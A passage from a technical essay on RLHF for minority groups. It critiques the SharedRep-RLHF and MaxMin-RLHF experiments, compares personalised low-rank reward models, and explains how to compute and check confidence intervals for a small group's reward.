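At a minority share of 5 per cent, SharedRep-RLHF more than doubled the minority's score and raised its win rate from 4.9 to 25.3 per cent, which is the "up to 20%" gain in the paper's abstract. But at 15 and 20 per cent, MaxMin-RLHF had the higher minority score, and its minority win rate was 5.6 and 8.9 points higher, respectively. Mukherjee and colleagues report a win-rate gain of 9.8 to 20.39 points for this task but don't say that the range covers only the three smaller shares.

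MaxMin-RLHF scores higher when the minority supplies 1 per cent of the data than when it supplies 5 or 10 per cent. If sampling error in the minority's reward were the main cause of low scores, the smallest sample should normally do worst. SharedRep-RLHF's minority score falls from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share grows twentyfold.

The MaxMin-RLHF run with a minority share of 5 per cent is also unusual because the policy gave very short answers, which suited the majority. The difference between the two groups' scores is 0.8 times the difference between brevity and Socratic style, so brevity was 0.69 higher than Socratic style on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 higher at a minority share of 1 per cent. The short answers could have resulted from training that mostly followed the majority's reward, or from a minority reward model that had learned to favour short answers. In either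 case, the headline comparison is with an exceptionally poor baseline run.

The stated errors of 0.002 to 0.004 are far too small to explain these swings. They probably measure variation between test responses, not between training runs. The paper reports no results from repeated training with different random starts, so readers cannot tell how much of the pattern another run would reproduce.

The losses at 15 and 20 per cent are consistent with the shared layer pulling the minority's reward towards the majority's. This would reduce noise when the minority had few comparisons, but it would also add bias, which would matter more once the minority had many. The bias could be large on GSM8K, because the groups agree only on correctness and prefer opposite lengths. This explanation is tentative because the baseline is irregular.

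### Dialogue: a small gain and a large loss

The HH experiment used 10,000 prompts. If each prompt provided one comparison, a 1 per cent minority share was 100 comparisons, as in the running example.

| Minority share | Minority: MaxMin | Minority: SharedRep | Majority: MaxMin | Majority: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.038 | 0.017 | −0.119 | −0.329 |
| 10% | −0.057 | −0.030 | −0.221 | −0.244 |
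| Gold policy | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.442 | 0.442 |

The paper gives errors for both methods of 0.024 on the minority's scores and about 0.015 on the majority's. If these are standard errors and the runs are independent, the minority's gain is about 1.6 standard errors at 1 per cent and 0.8 at 10 per cent, so neither gain is strong evidence of an improvement. The majority's loss of 0.21 at 1 per cent is about ten standard errors.

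The scores can be separated here too, because the minority's score is helpfulness alone. At 1 per cent, helpfulness rose by 0.055, while the average harmlessness score fell from −0.15 to −0.48. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise win rates instead, which at 1 per cent rose slightly, from 33 to 34 per cent for the minority and from 41 to 43 per cent for the majority.

### Policy scores and reward error

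None of these results measures the quantity in the claimed bound. A policy's score depends on the reward model, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the starting model, and which group the algorithm treats as worst off, so a more accurate reward model can lead to a worse policy in a particular run. The paper doesn't report the share of held-out minority pairs that each reward model ranks correctly, which would be more direct evidence.

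Parameter error would be hard to define here. The gold scores come from response lengths and other networks, so there is no reason for them to be exactly linear in GPT-2's features. The simulated annotators also always chose the response with the higher gold score, even when the difference was tiny, whereas the Bradley-Terry model makes near-ties close to coin tosses. No finite reward parameter produces such deterministic choices. The experiments therefore lack the noise that averaging is meant to reduce in the theory, and the main difficulty is predicting unseen pairs from a limited number of examples.

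Choices this consistent are also likely to be separated, so the size of each group's reward depends on when reward training stops. Both methods compare these sizes, so the stopping point may influence which group they train the policy on.

The experiments may not have used the confidence sets. The paper lists the penalty for drift from the starting model among its training settings, but not λ, a norm limit or a confidence radius, and it gives no value for the constant in the claimed radius. The runs probably left out the uncertainty penalty. If so, the policy results can't show whether the claimed confidence sets have the right width.

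### Why an extra layer could help two groups

With two groups and K of at least 2, the shared directions can represent any pair of linear rewards, so a lower-dimensional model cannot explain the gains. The results for different K support this. On IMDb, the minority's score improved most at K = 32, the largest value tried. On GSM8K, the results hardly changed with K when the minority share was 5 per cent, and K = 8 did best when it was 10 per cent.

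How the network trains is a more plausible explanation. Let M be the majority and m the minority, with shares p_M and p_m of the comparisons. Let g_M and g_m be the gradients of the groups' average losses with respect to their own reward parameters. If the group weights stay fixed, a gradient step of size s on B changes the minority's reward parameter by

−s·[ p_M⟨w_M, w_m⟩g_M + p_m‖w_m‖²g_m ].

The g_M term comes entirely from the majority's comparisons. Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.4) for the majority and (0.4, 0.6) for the minority, and the minority supplies 1 per cent of the data. The coefficients are then 0.475 for the majority's gradient and 0.0052 for the minority's, so at first the minority's reward is learned mostly from the majority's comparisons.

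A simple approximation shows how long this lasts. If both losses are quadratic with the same curvature in every direction and training starts from zero, the minority's parameter first approaches

(⟨w_M, w_m⟩/‖w_M‖²)·θ̂_M,

which is 0.92 times the majority's estimate in this example. It then moves to the minority's own separate fit, but almost 700 times more slowly. Stopping early therefore works like partial pooling towards the majority, even though the fully trained model would give each group its separate fit.

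In practice, the weights also change, and they may start with opposite signs, in which case the minority's learned reward would at first be the reverse of the majority's. But once the majority's data have made B large in one direction, a small change in w_m adds or removes a lot of the majority's reward. Training on the minority's comparisons can then quickly set a single number for how much of the majority's reward to include. This would explain why brevity improved so much on IMDb and sentiment so little.

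The number of training updates may matter as much as the shared layer. The diagram in the MaxMin-RLHF paper shows each group's output being trained on that group's comparisons alone. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so if each provides one comparison, a minority group that supplies 1 per cent of them has about 75. With batches of 64 and three passes through the data, a separate fit to the minority's comparisons gets six updates, while a joint fit to everyone's gets about 350.

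At the learning rate used on GSM8K, 0.0005, six updates move each weight by only about 0.003. Output weights added to GPT-2 typically start at random values of around 0.02, so the minority's reward might stay close to its random start. At a minority share of 20 per cent, a separate fit gets 72 updates, which may partly explain why MaxMin-RLHF does better there. On IMDb, with 25,000 reviews and batches of 512, a separate fit gets five updates at a minority share of 1 per cent, and a joint fit gets 245.

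Mukherjee and colleagues describe the backbone as frozen on all three tasks. This would rule out another possible cause, that the majority's comparisons improved the features the minority's output uses. The IMDb learning rate of 0.005 also suggests that they trained only the new layers, since a rate that high would probably damage GPT-2 if applied to the whole network.

A fairer comparison would give each group in MaxMin-RLHF its own extra linear layer and the same number of updates, and would repeat both methods from several random starts. It would also include complete pooling, with a single reward model for everyone (K = 1), because the published tests only use values of K from 2 to 32. That baseline might have done as well on IMDb, where most of the gain was in brevity.

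### Models of individual people

When each annotator has a separate reward, there are usually far more rewards than shared directions, so the directions do restrict what the model can fit. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a model over four months before the SharedRep-RLHF preprint. Each person's reward in that model is a weighted average of K basis rewards that everyone shares.

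In its simplest version, LoRe trains a linear layer with K outputs on top of frozen features, as SharedRep-RLHF does. Other versions use a small neural network for the basis rewards or also adjust earlier layers of the language model. For a new person, the developers keep the basis fixed and fit only the K weights to that person's comparisons. This is the two-stage procedure from the theory of shared directions, so the new person's own data still limit how precisely the weights can be estimated.

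Unlike SharedRep-RLHF's loss, LoRe's averages over each person's comparisons before summing across people, so everyone counts equally. Applied to the ten groups in the running example, this would raise the small group's share of the loss from 1 to 10 per cent, making the fit less likely to miss a preference that only this group holds. But each of the group's comparisons would count 11 times as much as one from a large group, which makes the average noisier. With these weights, 10,000 comparisons would estimate something all groups share about as precisely as 5,500 equally weighted ones. The rule also gives no extra weight to a minority made up of a few individuals among thousands.

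Bose and colleagues compare their model, LoRe, with two earlier ones, PAL and VPL. In PAL, each person has an ideal point, which is a mixture of a few prototypes, and the reward depends on how close a response is to that point. A second version of PAL, in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, is a special case of LoRe's formula. VPL trains a network that turns a person's comparisons into a short code and predicts rewards from the code, so a new person needs no separate fit.

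*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses the same idea, describing people by their weights on learned features of the reward. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* applies low-rank structure to the small trainable matrices that developers add to a language model to fine-tune it.

### Error against the number of comparisons per person

A rough calculation shows how many comparisons a new person would need to supply. Suppose the shared directions are known exactly, the feature differences are normally distributed with an identity design matrix, and the person's reward parameter has length 1. The share of pairs that the estimate ranks wrongly is then the angle between the estimated and true parameters, divided by 180 degrees. The table uses the large-sample approximation, which is optimistic for the smallest samples. In the last column,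 a quarter of the squared length of the person's reward parameter lies outside the shared directions.

| Comparisons from the new person | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 3, a quarter outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20% | 31% | 27% |
| 50 | 13% | 24% | 22% |
| 100 | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| 400 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 17% |

With 19 comparisons per person, the median in PRISM, a model that fits only three weights still puts a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. With 50 comparisons, a model with three directions that cannot represent a quarter of the person's reward does slightly better than a model with ten directions that can represent all of it. So the number of directions (K) that predicts best may be too small to represent an unusual person accurately, in which case more comparisons from that person help very little.

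*One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests such models with similar amounts of data, using PRISM and a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. It uses half the people to learn the shared part of the model and the other half to test adaptation. The Reddit dataset has 40 people, so 20 supply 100 or 150 comparisons each for the shared part, and each of the other 20 supplies 50.

That leaves only 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons for learning what people have in common. With K = 3 and d = 50, the formula K(d+U)/N gives a squared error of 0.105 or 0.07 for the shared directions, ignoring constants, compared with 3/50 = 0.06 for a new person's weights. More data from other people would still help noticeably here. In PRISM, the adaptation half of a typical person's data would have only about ten comparisons, so the weights would probably be the larger source of error.

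Two recent tests suggest that fitting a model more closely to each person does not always help. *PersonalLLM*, a dataset for research on personalisation, simulates people as weighted combinations of ten reward models. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) sampled five of these simulated people and gave each method 50 examples per person. Two methods that combine several expert reward models got worse after adapting to the new people. A simpler method that reweights a fixed set of models did better, and the paper's own method, which uses a sparse set of experts, did best.

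The single reward model in that test already scored 92.4 out of 100 on average, which left little room for improvement. The score was high partly because each test pair consisted of a person's highest- and lowest-ranked responses. Such pairs are easy to order, even for a model that can't predict the person's closer choices.

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), VPL performed best among the models that factor rewards into shared and personal parts, including PAL and LoRe. A new method matched VPL within noise on all three datasets, using only a profile built from each person's content and no preference comparisons. The test measured how much the best of 64 generated texts overlapped with a reference text, so it is weak evidence about reward error. Still, the result suggests that information such as people's past reviews may partly replace comparisons when they supply few.

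*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a probability distribution for each person instead of a single point and derives the weights from it. This accounts for the uncertainty in the weights when a person has made only a few comparisons. Its experiments average over five random seeds that change both the starting values and the data split, so it is easier to separate a method's effect from chance.

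### People unlike the rest

Average accuracy over many people can hide poor results for a few. In the test with five simulated people, the single reward model was accurate between 91.5 and 94.8 per cent of the time for four of them, but 87.2 per cent for the fifth. Its error rate was therefore about 13 per cent for that person and averaged about 6 per cent for the others.

Experiments with simulated people of this kind cannot test the assumption of shared directions. The simulated rewards are combinations of ten known models, so ten directions are always enough to describe them. A real annotator may care about something that nobody else in the dataset cares about.

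The usual way of choosing test subjects also favours pooling. Researchers decide at random who supplies the shared data and who is used for testing, so each test subject is likely to resemble many of the people who supplied the shared data. *One Adapts to Any* also removes people with little data, keeping 1,287 participants with at least six conversations in PRISM and 40 people with at least 50 comparisons in the Reddit dataset. This makes evaluation more reliable but excludes some of the people whose rewards are hardest to estimate.

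LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, as in SharedRep-RLHF, so the model cannot represent a new person whose preferences are the opposite of every basis reward. The basis is already fixed, so that person's comparisons cannot correct it. Allowing negative weights would solve this problem, but the model still could not represent a preference outside the span of the basis.

A more informative test would exclude a whole group when learning the shared directions. For example, researchers could fit the directions without PRISM's 31 Muslim participants, then estimate each of those participants' weights from a few of their comparisons and check the predictions on their remaining comparisons. Repeating this with random sets of 31 people would show how much of the error comes from having few comparisons and how much comes from the group's differences from the people who supplied the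 shared data.

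## Computing and checking a confidence set for a small group

Developers can't compute the theoretical confidence sets as printed, because the radii contain unspecified constants. For example, the penalty in the pseudocode for SharedRep-RLHF depends on C, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe only as a universal constant. With the constants from the proof, the small group's radius is about 8.5, which is too large to be informative. In practice, statisticians estimate the width of an interval from the data, using approximations that become accurate in large samples. A group with 100 comparisons from five people may be too small for these approximations to be accurate.

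### Four ways to compute an interval

Each method below gives a 95 per cent interval for one reward difference, ⟨θ_u, a⟩, where a is the difference between the features of two responses.

The simplest method uses the Fisher information, which for a separate fit is the total curvature of the loss at the estimate. If p̂ᵢ is the fitted probability of the choice in comparison i, the information is H = Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)δᵢδᵢᵀ, summed over the group's comparisons. Its inverse approximates the covariance of θ̂_u, so the interval is

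⟨θ̂_u, a⟩ ± 1.96·√(aᵀH⁻¹a).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, presents such intervals as a natural starting point. It warns that valid inference must also account for dependence between comparisons and for models that don't fit exactly.

The sandwich variance allows for both. Let g_j be the gradient of the total loss over annotator j's comparisons, evaluated at the estimate. The covariance is then

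H⁻¹·(Σ_j g_j g_jᵀ)·H⁻¹.

If a person's choices all depart from the model in the same direction, the departures add up in g_j and widen the interval.

Profile likelihood gives an interval without a covariance matrix. The developers fix the reward difference at some value t, refit the other parameters, and keep t in the interval if twice the drop in total log-likelihood from its maximum is at most 3.84. The interval can be lopsided, which suits small samples. The method still treats the comparisons as independent.

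To bootstrap a confidence set, the developers draw annotators with replacement, keeping each person's comparisons together, and refit the model. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95 per cent of the estimated differences.

A confidence set for all the weights at once is wider. With 50 features, it extends 8.2 standard errors in every direction instead of 1.96, because the quantile rises from 3.84 to 67.5 in 50 dimensions. A policy that searches many responses for the highest score needs this wider set, because the narrower interval is reliable only for a single response chosen in advance.

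### How the methods behave with few comparisons

With 100 comparisons and 50 features, a separate fit has no finite estimate at least half the time. Even when an estimate exists, the inverse information may approximate its error poorly. Li and Xu simulated 3,000 datasets at each sample size, choosing pairs to be as informative as possible. With 50 features, most datasets of up to 150 comparisons had no finite estimate, and the typical error was close to the value implied by the inverse information only with about 1,650 comparisons or more. With 24 features, based on a survey about flights, nearly every dataset had a finite estimate by about 192 comparisons, but the errors were still well above the implied value.

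Those 1,650 comparisons amount to 33 per weight. The small group has the same ratio if K = 3 and the shared directions are known, so large-sample intervals might be adequate for its weights. Li and Xu's results support using Firth's correction for a separate fit because it was much more stable, although they know of no finite-sample error bounds for it in high dimensions.

Before trusting any interval, developers should test for separation, which Li and Xu do with a linear programme.

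The earlier example with ten pairs shows what can go wrong otherwise. Formality is the only feature, with a true weight of 1.5, and the group picks the more formal response in all ten pairs. Suppose a different annotator judged each pair.

| Method | 95% interval for the weight |
|---|---|
| Inverse information, norm limit 2 | 0.09 to 3.91 |
| Inverse information, norm limit 5 | −2.60 to 12.60 |
| Sandwich, norm limit 5 | 4.38 to 5.62 |
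| Annotator bootstrap, norm limit 5 | 5.00 to 5.00 |
| Profile likelihood, no limit | 1.55 upwards |
| Profile likelihood with Firth's correction | 1.00 to 7.90 |

The sandwich estimator and the bootstrap do worst, because they give narrow intervals that miss the true value. At the norm limit, the model predicts all ten choices almost perfectly, so the gradients used in the sandwich estimator are nearly zero. Every bootstrap resample consists of ten formal choices, so every refit ends at the same norm limit.

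The profile-likelihood interval correctly has no upper limit, since the data don't rule out an arbitrarily strong preference, but its lower limit is slightly too high. Over repeated datasets of ten pairs, the ordinary interval contains the true weight 84 per cent of the time, and the interval with Firth's correction contains it 98 per cent of the time. The corrected interval is therefore the safest of the four methods here.

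### Five people and 100 comparisons

The small group's 100 comparisons come from about five people, who may differ from one another. Suppose each makes 20 comparisons between a formal and an informal response, and two choices by the same person have a correlation of ρ = 0.1. If m is the number of comparisons per person, the data are worth about

N_u/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 100/2.9 ≈ 34

independent comparisons, and intervals should be 1.7 times as wide. A correlation of 0.1 doesn't require extreme disagreement. If the group as a whole chooses the formal response with probability 0.60, it means that individual members' probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

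| Annotators | Comparisons each | Total | Equivalent independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 34 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 71 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

If the developers want to estimate the wider group's reward, five people can't provide more information than 50 independent comparisons would, however many comparisons they make. If the developers only want to describe those five people's average choices, differences between the five are not a source of error.

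The right value of ρ is unknown. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that nobody has measured this correlation directly among RLHF annotators, though studies of other clustered human data show that such correlations can be substantial.

Evidence from ratings suggests that ignoring differences between individual annotators can seriously understate uncertainty. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalyses POPQUORN, a dataset of text annotations that records who made each one. In the original model, Black annotators differed from the reference group by 0.183 points, with a standard error of 0.045. Allowing each annotator a personal baseline left the difference almost unchanged but raised its standard error to 0.160 and the p-value from 0.00004 to 0.24. The increase in standard error could be smaller for comparisons, because a habit of giving high ratings cancels out when the same person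 compares two responses.

The same statistical problem arises in evaluating language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a cluster as a single observation if all the observations in it are perfectly correlated. In a simulation in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025), only the method that accounted for clusters reached 95 per cent coverage.

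With five annotators, even methods that allow for clusters need a correction. In the simplest case, estimating a mean when annotators' averages are normally distributed, an uncorrected 95 per cent sandwich interval contains the true mean only about 85 per cent of the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the value for a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and multiplying the standard error by √(5/4) restores 95 per cent coverage but makes the interval 58 per cent wider.

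No such correction works for a separate fit with 50 features. The five gradients g_j sum to zero at an unpenalised estimate, so the sandwich covariance has rank at most four and gives zero width in at least 46 of the 50 dimensions. A bootstrap resample omits at least one annotator 96 per cent of the time, which leaves at most 80 distinct comparisons, and these are nearly always separated. It is more workable to use profile likelihood with Firth's correction, multiply the cut-off of 3.84 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and repeat the calculation for several assumed values of ρ. With ρ = 0.1 the cut-off becomes 11.1. The adjustment is rough, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on assuming independence.

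### Including the uncertainty in the shared directions

In a joint fit, B̂ is also an estimate, and its error affects θ̂_u = B̂ŵ_u. The Fisher information can account for this error if it is computed for B and all the weights together.

For a comparison i from group v, the model's reward gap is ⟨δᵢ, B w_v⟩. Its derivatives are δᵢw_vᵀ with respect to B and Bᵀδᵢ with respect to w_v. Put these numbers into one long vector qᵢ, with zeros for the other groups' weights. The joint information is then H = Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)qᵢqᵢᵀ over all N comparisons. A small change in the parameters changes θ_u by

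dB·w_u + B·dw_u.

If J is the matrix that turns parameter changes into this change in θ_u, the covariance of θ̂_u is approximately JH⁺Jᵀ. Here H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions where H is zero. Such directions always exist, because many combinations of B and the weights give the same rewards, but J sends them to zero as well. (If the weights must sum to one, the developers first write the last weight as one minus the others.)

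For the same reason, intervals should be computed for θ_u or for reward differences, not for entries of B or w_u. In the earlier example with columns (−1, 0) and (0.5, 1), swapping the two columns along with their weights leaves every reward unchanged but changes the first entry of B from −1 to 0.5. A bootstrap that mixed the two orderings would give that entry a wide and meaningless interval.

Treating B̂ as known means keeping only the part of H that belongs to w_u. With K = 3 and 50 features, the interval then has zero width for any reward difference perpendicular to the three columns, a space of 47 dimensions. For other differences it has positive width but is still too narrow. In the running example, under the rough two-part formula, the weights contribute 0.03 to the squared error and B contributes 0.018 at perfect diversity. If the two errors contribute to a reward difference in that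 proportion and are normally distributed, an interval that omits the error in B covers the truth 88 per cent of the time. At ν = 0.1, where B contributes 0.18, coverage falls to 54 per cent.

Profile likelihood and the bootstrap include this error if each refit updates B as well as the weights. For the bootstrap, this requires resampling annotators in every group. The joint loss isn't convex, so each refit should start from several points. The usual approximations for all these methods can fail if the weights can't be negative, as in SharedRep-RLHF, and one is estimated at zero. None of the methods covers the error from a group's true parameter lying outside the shared directions.

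Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the same approach for a related model. Everyone in their model shares one reward, but a factor that depends on age, education and other characteristics determines how closely each person's choices follow it. They estimate the reward and this factor together and derive intervals from the joint information. If H_rr and H_ff are the blocks for the reward and the factor, and H_rf is the block that links them, the information left for the reward is

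H_rr − H_rf·H_ff⁻¹·H_rfᵀ.

The subtracted term is the loss from not knowing the factor. The factor can strengthen, weaken or reverse the common reward, but it can't represent one group caring about formality and another about length. The method therefore has to be adapted before it can be used for group rewards. In a joint fit with shared directions, B and the other groups' weights would replace the factor.

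Liu and colleagues checked their intervals by simulating independent comparisons with five unknown parameters. The intervals for four rewards had coverage of 92 to 94 per cent with 200 comparisons, about 92 per cent with 400 and about 95 per cent with 600.

Liu and colleagues also assume that comparisons are independent in their application to PRISM, with less justification. They use 42,306 comparisons from 1,500 people, about 28 each, and estimate a coefficient of 0.252 for annotators aged 45 to 54, with an interval from 0.247 to 0.257. A person's age is the same in all of their comparisons, so dependence among those comparisons matters a great deal for this coefficient. Liu and colleagues also treat the overlapping pairs from each conversation's first round as independent.

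Liu and colleagues' main interval for the difference between two rewards can also have the wrong width, because it adds the variances of the two rewards. They add them on the grounds that the responses come from different language models, but both rewards use the same estimated parameter, so their errors are correlated. Suppose the two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the estimated weights have independent errors with variance 1. The sum of the variances is 3, but the variance of the difference is 1, because the error in the first weight cancels. The interval is then 1.7 times too wide. If the features pointed in opposite directions, it would be too narrow. Applying the covariance to the feature difference a avoids both errors. Liu and colleagues also give a wider interval for dependent responses, which is safe in either case.

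They then used the lower end of each reward's interval to pick the best of 20 to 128 generated answers. In 17 of 20 comparisons, a separate reward model scored these picks higher than picks based on the estimate alone. This suggests that using the lower end improves selection, but it doesn't test whether the intervals contain the true reward.

Other recent methods relax different assumptions. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) gives intervals for preference scores that vary with the prompt and allows flexible learners such as neural networks. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives asymptotically valid intervals under weak assumptions. Both methods correct a fitted model for its bias, but they were developed to compare language models, not to estimate a minority's reward. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) uses a reward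 model closer to one with shared directions, but it gives a non-asymptotic analysis rather than asymptotic confidence sets.

### A simulation to measure coverage

Since no theorem settles how these intervals behave for a small group in a joint fit, the most direct check is a simulation with known rewards. A suitable design keeps N at 10,000, with ten groups and d = 50, and varies the small group's share:

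- N_u is 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000, and the other nine groups split the remainder equally.
- The true number of shared directions is 1, 3 or 9, and ν ranges from 0.03 to 1. In a separate set of runs, only the small group has weight on one of the directions.
- Feature differences are normal and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A second version divides the small group into annotators with 20 comparisons each and lets their rewards vary enough to give ρ = 0.1.
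- Each dataset gets a separate fit, a fit with K = 1 and joint fits with K = 3, 9 and 10, from several starting points.

For the small group, the simulation should record the squared error of θ̂_u, the width of each interval and whether the interval contains the true reward difference. Some of these differences should be perpendicular to the estimated shared directions. With 2,000 datasets per setting, a coverage rate near 95 per cent has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Separated datasets should be kept in the count, because dropping them would leave only the easier cases.

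The developers can test the claimed bound even though its constant, C, is unspecified. The bound is valid with K = 1, so they can choose C to give 95 per cent coverage there and keep that value for larger K. If the claim is correct, coverage will then be at least 95 per cent in every setting. The two-part formula gives very different predictions, which the following table shows for K = 3, without constants. The last column assumes normal errors and ν = 1.

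| N_u | Error, separate fit | Error, joint fit, ν = 1 | Error, joint fit, ν = 0.1 | Error, claimed bound | Predicted coverage of the claimed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.318 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 19% |
| 30 | 1.7 | 0.118 | 0.28 | 0.005 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 47% |
| 300 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 66% |

These are predictions rather than results, and missing constants could change them considerably. The figures for separate fits with 10 and 30 comparisons are only nominal, because data sets that small are always linearly separable, so the error depends on the penalty. At ν = 0.1, the formula implies that joint fitting stops helping once the small group has about 260 comparisons. In the runs where only the small group uses one of the directions, the formula predicts no gain from joint fitting at any sample size.

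Two settings are also useful for checking the code. With K = 10, the joint fit should match the separate fits if both use the same norm limit and no other penalty. With K = 1 and identical groups, the joint fit should match a single fit to all 10,000 comparisons. If the fitted K is too small to represent the group, coverage should fall as N_u grows, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

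### Choosing K and testing whether pooling fits the group

K is unknown in real data, so developers usually have to choose the value that best predicts held-out comparisons. For a small group, they should hold out all of an annotator's comparisons together. Otherwise the model can learn that person's habits from some comparisons and appear to predict the group well on the rest. With five annotators, they can leave out one at a time, fit the model to everyone else, and predict that person's 20 choices.

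The small group's held-out data can't determine K precisely. Suppose two values of K rank 20 of its 100 held-out pairs differently, and one value is right on 12 of them and the other on 8. Their accuracies differ by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5 even if all the choices are independent. The average loss over all held-out comparisons can be estimated much more precisely, but it can be low even if the model omits a direction that matters only to the small group.

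A reasonable compromise is to use all groups to narrow K to a few values, then compare those values, complete pooling and a penalised separate fit by their log loss on the small group's held-out data. Log loss uses the predicted probabilities, so it can detect differences that don't change any ranking. The bootstrap should repeat the choice of K in every resample, because otherwise the interval does not account for how that choice varies with the data.

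Developers can also test the pooled model on a preference they suspect it misses. Suppose all 100 held-out pairs differ in formality, and the model predicts that the group will choose the more formal response 60 per cent of the time, but the group does so only 45 per cent of the time. If the choices are independent, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points and the gap is about three standard errors, which is strong evidence against the model. If five annotators made 20 comparisons each and ρ = 0.1, the standard error rises to 8.3 points and the gap is only 1.8 standard errors. With 20 annotators making five comparisons each, the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors, so recruiting more members of the group would make the test more sensitive without adding comparisons.
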